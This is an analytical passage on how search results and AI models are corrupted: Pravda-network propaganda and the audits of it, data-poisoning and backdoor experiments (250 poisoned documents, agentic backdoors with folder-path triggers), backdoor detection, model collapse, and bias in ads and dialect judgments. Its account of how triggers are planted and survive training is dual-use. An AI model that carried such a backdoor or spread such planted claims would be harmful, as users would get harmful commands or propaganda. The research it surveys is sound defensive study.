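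Ray concludes that Google has learned to discount self-praise, but simply counting mentions might produce much the same result. If four small firms each rank themselves first and all of them also list Asana, then Asana has four mentions and each small firm has one. A firm could get round this by setting up several apparently independent sites that praise it, which would work like a link farm but with praise instead of links. Ray sells advice to companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

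Google had released four spam updates by October 2026. *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google staff said there was much more new content than before and that they were using AI to catch more of the spam. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Mueller, who works at Google, expects its systems to catch up with the self-promotional lists eventually. He may well be right, though Google took about three years to fix the "miserable failure" search results.

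### The Pravda network

The most heavily studied case of planted pages is the Pravda network, a group of political websites unrelated to the older site Pravda.ru. It began in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. They only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The French government agency Viginum traced the network to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

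Hardly anybody reads these pages. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the pages were really meant for software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The idea was public by January 2025, when John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

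NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. He had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

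The headline figure of a third measures how often chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had also published, not how often Pravda was the cause. Only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, and some of those debunked the claim. So at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a falsehood didn't link to a Pravda article. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources, but other answers may have drawn on the Russian outlets that Pravda copies.

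Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, giving 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The researchers mainly argue that if Pravda had successfully groomed the models, its links should have turned up across all kinds of prompt. Five prompts that closely followed obscure Pravda stories produced 20 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, and five prompts from NewsGuard produced the other 14. Three prompts about famous falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked produced 96 answers, none of which linked to Pravda. The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, in which the software cites Pravda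 because it finds nothing better.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. Its report, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), counted every answer that cited a source attributed to the Russian state, whether or not the answer was false. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to those that demanded evidence for a fixed view. Only two links in the test led to Pravda.

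| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 | 15, each in five languages |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Main result | 34% repeated a false claim | 5% supported a false claim | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 12% | 8% | Under 1% |

### Why the audits disagree

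NewsGuard's main figure is nearly seven times that of Alyukov and colleagues, but the shares of answers that link to Pravda are closer, at 12% and 8%. The chatbots in both audits seem to have come across the network's pages fairly often, so most of the disagreement is about how they handled the claims.

NewsGuard's result depends partly on its prompts. A third of them deliberately sought misinformation, some with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards, but NewsGuard's report gives a single rate for all three styles of prompt. The average would be 33% if the hostile prompts had produced misinformation 70% of the time and the other two styles 15% each, or if all three had produced it 33% of the time. An ordinary user, who isn't seeking misinformation, would be more than twice as likely to get it in the second case.

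The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that they did not, including smaller ones. The products may have changed between the tests.

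ISD asked about large subjects such as NATO and peace talks, which thousands of reliable pages cover. If the data void explanation is right, Pravda links should be rare in answers to such questions. ISD found almost none, which is useful support from a separate team. Alyukov and colleagues' own evidence is more limited because it rests on a comparison with just three prompts about famous falsehoods.

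The two explanations also conflict less than they seem to. A network that republishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. That is a fair argument about intent, but the user gets the same false answer whether or not the network targeted the void.

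None of these three audits tested an ordinary search engine with the same prompts, so they can't show whether the chatbots made matters worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison. Working with NewsGuard, NPR asked popular chatbots and the largest search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that had first appeared since December 2025. NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. A year earlier, NewsGuard had found that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers, according to Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI and other chatbots lie twice as often*. The two tests used different questions, but NPR's result is a good reason not to present the 2025 rates as current.

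### Pravda in the training data

Audits of the sources chatbots cite can detect propaganda retrieved from the web, but they reveal little about whether propaganda has entered a model's weights. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, therefore searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

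DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which goes beyond its evidence. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items. Even if one release held all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up one in 50,000 of its items. DFRLab also couldn't test whether any model had memorised them. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda had published most of its articles.

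The same model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could recover nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers filter and deduplicate their data before training, and some screen for the Pravda network specifically. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, lists the network among the domains the model's developers excluded.

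### One answer in place of a list

Planting a false page today involves much the same work as link spamming did in 2003, and the search engine's role in finding the page has changed little. The main difference is that a model then restates the page's content in its own words. Ray told the BBC that "AI just gives you one answer", whereas Google used to give people ten links and leave them to do their own research.

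The answer often has links too, but people in Pew's browsing study clicked one on only 1% of the pages with a summary. This is good evidence that people seldom open the sources, but weaker evidence that they check less than they used to. Pew didn't record why people clicked, and many who opened an ordinary search result probably just wanted to read it. Some people may also look at a source's name without clicking.

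Readers who check a chatbot's sources can still be misled. ChatGPT cited an RT article in answers about Ukrainian war crimes, but the link was to an obscure Azerbaijani site that had reposted it, so the address didn't show that it came from RT. Among the 30 answers in Alyukov and colleagues' audit that cited Pravda without endorsing the falsehood, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Searching elsewhere may not help. In experiments published in 2024, Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them, particularly when the search returned low-quality pages.

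This puts more of the burden on the companies. They can block a domain from retrieval without changing the model, which is much easier than removing a memorised book. Maristany de las Casas wants them to share a list of Russian state-attributed sources, so that each chatbot can block or label them. NewsGuard points out that Pravda keeps adding domains, and that even if these were blocked, the claims would remain on the sites it copies. Search engines already show warnings for some data voids, but Alyukov and colleagues say they do so inconsistently and that little is known about whether chatbots pass the warnings on.

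Alyukov and colleagues also recommend filling the voids by supporting news organisations that cover neglected subjects. In Harwick, that would mean paying the *Courier* to find out who maintained the footbridge and publish the answer. AI summaries make this harder, because a newspaper that loses visits to them has less money for such reporting.

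## Corrupted training data

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. False text in the training data can go on affecting the model's answers after the page it came from is gone, because training has already changed the weights. By contrast, someone who wants a chatbot to retrieve a false page has to keep that page online. Training data can also deteriorate unintentionally, when new models are trained on the output of older ones.

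### Spam filters and Tay

Attacks on training data are older than language models. Email filters in the early 2000s learned from messages that users had marked as spam or legitimate, and scored new messages by their words. Suppose "council" has appeared in 40 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. A simple filter gives the word a spam score of 10 out of 50, or 20%. An attacker sends 100 spam messages padded with ordinary words, including "council", and the user correctly marks them all as spam. The score rises to 110 out of 150, or 73%, and the filter may start to block legitimate emails from the council.

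In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley tested attacks of this kind on SpamBayes, a free spam filter. They made it useless while controlling only 1% of the messages it learned from. An attacker could also keep the victim from seeing a particular message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract.

The best-known case involving the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and designed to learn from conversations. Users organised to send it abuse, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours because it was posting racist messages and praising Hitler. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, which required no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but published few technical details, so it is unclear how much of the abuse changed the model. Today's chatbots don't usually change their weights during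 a conversation, so abusive messages usually can't alter the model immediately.

### Backdoors

Microsoft noticed Tay's behaviour within hours. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the user's question.

Researchers built backdoors into neural networks long before ChatGPT. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits the first to a 2013 paper by Geigel. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) starts with a 2017 experiment on image recognition, in which researchers added digital stickers to stop signs in the training pictures so that the network would misread signs with stickers. The researchers controlled the training data in these early experiments, whereas developers of language models take much of their data from the open web, where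 anyone can publish.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues reported the largest test of such poisoning up to then in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which combined ordinary text, a trigger and a run of random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

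The researchers measured this with perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average penalty, −ln p, which training is meant to reduce. A perplexity of 50 means each token was about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

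The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training text for a model with 600 million weights, but only 0.00016% of the text for the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models.

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That would be about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model in this test, and nearly nine million for Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The size of the training data would protect the largest models if an attack needed a fixed share of it, but adding clean data gives little protection if an attack needs a fixed number of documents. A bigger collection also offers more places to plant them.

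Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The main experiment has several limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and not very useful to most attackers. The team chose it because they could measure it without further training, and they didn't test whether it would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related test, a model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. All the models were much smaller than today's best.

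The result may not apply to false claims either. Hardly any clean document contains the trigger, so nothing else in the training data contradicts the 250 poisoned ones. In effect, the attacker creates a data void. Many accurate pages contradict a falsehood about the war in Ukraine, so the roughly 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl could easily have less effect than the 250 poisoned documents did. Far fewer pages would contradict a false claim about who maintained the Harwick footbridge.

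### Whether poison reaches and survives training

To affect a model, planted text first has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would do so. They worked on copies of crawled pages and posted nothing. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. The overall chance is

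0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is within the reach of automated commenting.

Comment spam is an old problem and was one reason search companies introduced the "nofollow" label. The label affects only links, so the words in the comment can still end up in a training set.

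Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. The models shifted towards the favoured company, but fine-tuning on clean conversations removed much of the shift. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a more durable effect with a triggered behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents presented the link between the trigger and a harmful command as an ordinary technical fact. One trigger was a company's name in a folder path, which could occur in a normal request, and the other was a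 rare string of characters. The table gives the share of test requests for which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

| Size of model | Company name in a folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

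This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but 0.1% of the data was about half a million documents. When the researchers used only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. A dangerous backdoor may therefore need far more than 250 documents, at least in models this small.

Model size also had opposite effects in the two studies, with larger models keeping less of the bias towards a company but more of the hidden command. The studies used different poisoned data and different fine-tuning, so their results are only roughly comparable. One possible reason for the difference is that clean conversations can correct a general preference but not a response to a trigger that never appears in them.

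### Finding and removing a backdoor

When Google finds a spam page, it can drop the page from its index, and anyone can repeat the search to check. But the developer of a poisoned model may not know it is poisoned. Testing every possible trigger is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases alone.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors its researchers had deliberately inserted. Retraining a large language model from scratch is also expensive, whereas the owner of a poisoned spam filter could cheaply clear its training history and start again. Unlearning methods might help, but only once someone has identified the behaviour to remove.

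Detection has improved. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for poisoned models. These models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and looks for likely triggers among them. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model.

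Other methods give partial results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that found phrases close to a model's trigger, such as "you are now deployed" for a trigger containing "DEPLOYMENT". None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so a defender would still have to work out the trigger from these clues. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in the weights without running the model. The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but an attacker who prepares for the test can defeat it.

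Developers can also try to clean the data before training, and some do this by having a language model rewrite web text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison that makes a model produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, presumably because a good rewrite keeps a text's meaning. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can prevent damage even if nobody has found the backdoor.

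### Artists who alter their own pictures

Some artists poison training data openly, using pictures they made themselves. A University of Chicago team led by Ben Zhao released two tools for this, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Both make changes to a picture that people barely notice but that affect what an image generator learns from it. Glaze disguises an artist's style, so that a model trained on her realistic portraits learns something closer to abstract painting. Nightshade disguises the subject, so that a model might learn to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

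Glaze is clearly self-defence, since it mainly hinders attempts to copy the artist who uses it. Nightshade, however, can make a model worse for everyone who uses the model. Its creators say they want to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that paying artists becomes the better option. A developer who licenses its pictures has little to fear, but a university researcher who downloads a public collection of images could be affected.

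In the Chicago team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's output for a particular subject. So few were enough because even a very large training set may contain relatively few pictures of any one subject. As with the 250 documents, the total size of the training set gives little protection.

Independent researchers have found ways around these tools. In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple image processing, such as enlarging the pictures with standard software, let people imitate artists' styles despite Glaze and similar tools. In 2025, another team presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove them. Developers can also keep a downloaded picture until a better removal method appears, and the artist can't update the protection on that copy. The tools may still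 deter companies that collect pictures carelessly, but they are unlikely to stop a determined one. There seems to be no public evidence that they have damaged a commercial model.

### Models trained on generated text

Errors could circulate on the web before generative AI. A journalist might copy a mistake from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor might then cite the article as proof. Language models could create a larger loop, because the text they generate is published online and later models train on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting deterioration "model collapse". The models first lose information about rare cases in their training data and eventually produce output with little variety.

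A normal curve shows how this happens. Suppose that the heights of adults in Harwick average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance, its square, is 100. A statistician measures M people, fits a normal curve to their heights and throws the measurements away. She then draws M artificial heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Each sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the average of the curve it came from, so the fitted variance tends to be too small. After t generations, its expected value is

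100 × (1 − 1/M)ᵗ.

If M is 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 generations about 37% is left, so the standard deviation is about 6 cm. If the average stayed at 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm would fall from one in 44 to about one in 2,000. The average also drifts, typically by about 8 cm over the 100 generations, because small sampling errors add up.

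Shumailov and colleagues correct the downward bias in their proof by dividing by M − 1 instead of M when they calculate the variance, but this doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero. The average holds steady because a few runs have very large variances for a while. Collapse takes roughly M generations, so it is slow when each generation has a lot of data.

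Suresh and colleagues also found that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. In their simple model, a firm's name that occurred twice would have about a 29% chance of surviving ten generations, while one that occurred 1,000 times would almost certainly survive.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models performed worse and made errors that the first would not have made. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

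Keeping all the original data helps more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two policies in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation's data replace the previous set, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, it is only

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large, which never exceeds 1.65. Each new batch is a smaller part of the growing total, so its errors matter less.

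Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people have exaggerated the danger of model collapse because many prominent papers assume that developers delete all their old data and train only on the latest model's output, which leading AI companies do not do. They also found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, for example, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because it had stopped rising.

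Some researchers remain more worried. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), Turgeman and Tirer studied a normal curve fitted to a growing mixture of real and generated data that could not be told apart. They proved that the fitted curve eventually converges on the true one if a fixed share of each new batch, however small, is real. However, convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated, and can become extremely slow as the real share approaches zero.

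New web text may be near that halfway point. Graphite, a search marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and estimated in 2025 that about half of new articles were mostly AI-generated, a share that had levelled off since late 2024. Ahrefs found some generated text on 74% of 900,000 new pages in April 2025, but only 2.5% of the pages seemed entirely generated. The 74% figure is higher than Graphite's estimate mainly because it counts pages with any generated text. Both studies rely on imperfect detectors. They also cover only new pages, so the share across the whole web is probably lower. Developers also filter the text they collect, and models have kept improving as generated text has spread.

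The more realistic danger is the loss of rare material, which Schaeffer and colleagues also take seriously. Archives from before 2022 contain very little generated text, so developers can use them to preserve a model's general command of language. But they contain nothing about a footbridge that closed later. If the *Courier*'s article is the only human account of the closure, and hundreds of generated pages repeat the uncorrected version, a developer who collects all of this text will have only one firsthand report.

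## Bias in search results, feeds and generated content

Training data can also carry prejudice that nobody put there deliberately. Search engines and social networks passed on prejudice long before language models did, through the pages they indexed and the clicks they learned from. Researchers need a point of comparison to measure a system's bias, such as the actual workforce or the training data. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because they choose different ones.

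### Advertisements and image searches

A search for Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, used to bring up an advertisement suggesting that she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this was part of a pattern. She searched for 2,184 full names of real people, with first names given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies.

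On Reuters.com, where Google supplied the advertisements, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for Black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names. On Google's own site, 92% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for white-identifying names. The gap on Google was larger as a share of all names searched, because white-identifying names rarely brought up the company's advertisements there. Sweeney's counts imply that about 40% of Black-identifying names produced an advertisement suggesting an arrest on Google, compared with about 4% of white-identifying names.

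Google let an advertiser submit several versions of an ad and learned which one people clicked most. If people who searched for Black-identifying names clicked the "arrested?" version slightly more often, Google would show it more often for those names, even if nobody at either company intended it. Instant Checkmate said it had assigned its ad texts by last name, not first name, which fits this explanation. But Sweeney could not see inside Google's system, so she left the cause open.

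Image search gave a slightly distorted picture of who does which job. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the top 100 Google images for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. In an occupation where half the workers were women, about 45% of the images would show women. There was weaker evidence that the results exaggerated stereotypes, showing a higher share of men in male-dominated jobs than the labour statistics did. Raters also found pictures that went against the stereotype slightly less professional. Many images of female construction workers, for example, were sexualised caricatures.

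These images had a small effect on what people believed. Kay and colleagues asked people how many women worked in an occupation, waited two weeks, showed them altered search results and asked again. The results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, so someone who first guessed 50% and then saw results showing 90% women would raise the guess to about 53%.

Facebook's advertising system also predicts who will be interested in an advertisement. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on advertisements to test the effect of these predictions. They gave Facebook the same target audience for several job advertisements and let it choose who saw them. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

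To test whether users' reactions caused this, the researchers made some images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the advertisements differently depending on the hidden picture, evidently because its software had classified the images and predicted who would want them. Budgets also affected who saw the advertisements. Those with very low budgets reached an audience that was more than 55% male, while the same advertisements with high budgets reached an audience less than 45% male, probably because other advertisers were bidding more to reach women. A small employer could therefore miss many women unintentionally.

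In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to compare the people who saw a housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it, and to reduce any differences between the two groups. It can do this because Facebook records who sees each advertisement.

### Age and gender on the web and in ChatGPT

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied the older web and language models in one project. They chose age because they could compare how it is represented with its true value. According to US census data, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age.

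A study of nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube found that women looked younger than men. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Nine language models also linked femininity with youth. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 out of a possible 1.

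Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether a search engine passes this bias on. They had 459 Americans search Google Images, some for pictures of occupations and the rest for pictures of unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had just picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the second group's, and those who had picked a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

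In June 2024, the team had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They gave it male and female names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave older men the highest marks, but it scored young women higher than young men.

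Nature Asia (2025) quotes the commentator Ana Macanovic, who sees this as evidence that AI models reproduce such biases and don't merely inherit them. That seems right, since ChatGPT invented the applicants' ages. Guilbeault and colleagues also write that ChatGPT amplifies the bias, which is true compared with the census but unproven compared with the web. ChatGPT's gap of 1.6 years is smaller than the gaps among celebrities, though résumés and celebrities are hardly comparable. A proper test would need the model's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

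Google Images could already harm an older woman looking for work, because the pictures it showed of other people influenced recruiters. A chatbot can write the bias into a document about the woman herself and then rate her lower because of it.

### How models judge a dialect

Sociolinguists have long measured prejudice by playing people recordings in different languages or dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this method to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and paired each with a version in standard American English. They gave a model one version, asked what a person who says this is like, and recorded the probability it assigned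 to each of a set of adjectives. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets.

A simple way to score the difference is

ln p(adjective | dialect) − ln p(adjective | standard English).

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The paired tweets mean the same thing and the model isn't given the speaker's race, so the dialect must account for the difference.

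Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans psychologists had recorded since 1933. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's top words were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". In an imaginary trial where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They sentenced murderers to death rather than life imprisonment 27.7% of the time when the text was in dialect and 22.8% when it was in standard English. No court decides cases this way, but the experiment shows that the association can affect decisions as well as word choice.

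Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Training with human feedback made the models' statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on their judgments of the dialect. According to the researchers, this is because developers recognise and remove open racism but have no procedure for hidden racism.

Later models have much the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same tweets from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the dialect versions worse, and the gap grew when they were given both versions side by side, as they might be when ranking job applicants.

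It grew again when Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect each tweet was in. Hofmann and colleagues had found that models are more positive when race is explicit, but they had named a group of people rather than a dialect. Developers may have taught their models to be careful about groups of people but not about dialects, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on what makes a good tenant, neighbour or roommate, using 260 sentences, each in four kinds of English. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English for tenants, but worse as the relationship became closer. Race alone can't explain the difference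 between the two Nigerian varieties, whose speakers share a nationality and race, so the prestige of the variety must matter too. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them. The study measured probabilities rather than actual housing decisions.

Kondapally and colleagues' models date from 2024, so their results may not hold for the latest commercial systems. Those systems are also harder to test because companies often restrict access to their models' output probabilities, a problem Hofmann and colleagues had with GPT-4.

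The prejudice has several possible sources. Web text includes people mocking the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research showing that data filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American language, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a language model's replies during fine-tuning, also tend to give texts in the dialect lower scores. Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but not consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

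This kind of prejudice has precedents too. Landlords have turned callers away because of how they spoke, and Abdullah and Orji cite research in which software for detecting abusive posts rated African American English as more toxic than equivalent standard English. But a user who checks a chatbot for bias by asking its opinion of Black people will get a reassuring answer, and that answer is little evidence of how the chatbot will treat a Black applicant's letter.

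### Does a model exaggerate its training data?

Bias amplification is the skew of a system's output minus the skew of its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure skew as the distance from an even split between women and men:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. In their example, 25% of the training images of engineers show women, but only 10% of the generated ones do. The amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

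This amplification is surprising, because training rewards a model for matching its data. Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions are public, and found an average amplification of 12.57 points across 62 occupations. They then showed that much of it came from differences between the researchers' prompts and the training captions. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" doesn't mention gender, but captions often do, particularly when the person's gender is unusual for the job. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones.

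Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them women. With those percentages, 64 women and 560 men have captions that don't mention gender. Women make up 20% of all the pictures but only about 10% of those whose captions resemble the prompt. A model that draws women 10% of the time accurately reproduces their share of the relevant pictures, but comparing its output with all the pictures gives an amplification of 40 − 30 = 10 points.

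The table shows how the average amplification fell as the researchers made the comparison fairer.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All training images whose captions name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 points |
| Images generated from the training captions themselves | 0.68 points |

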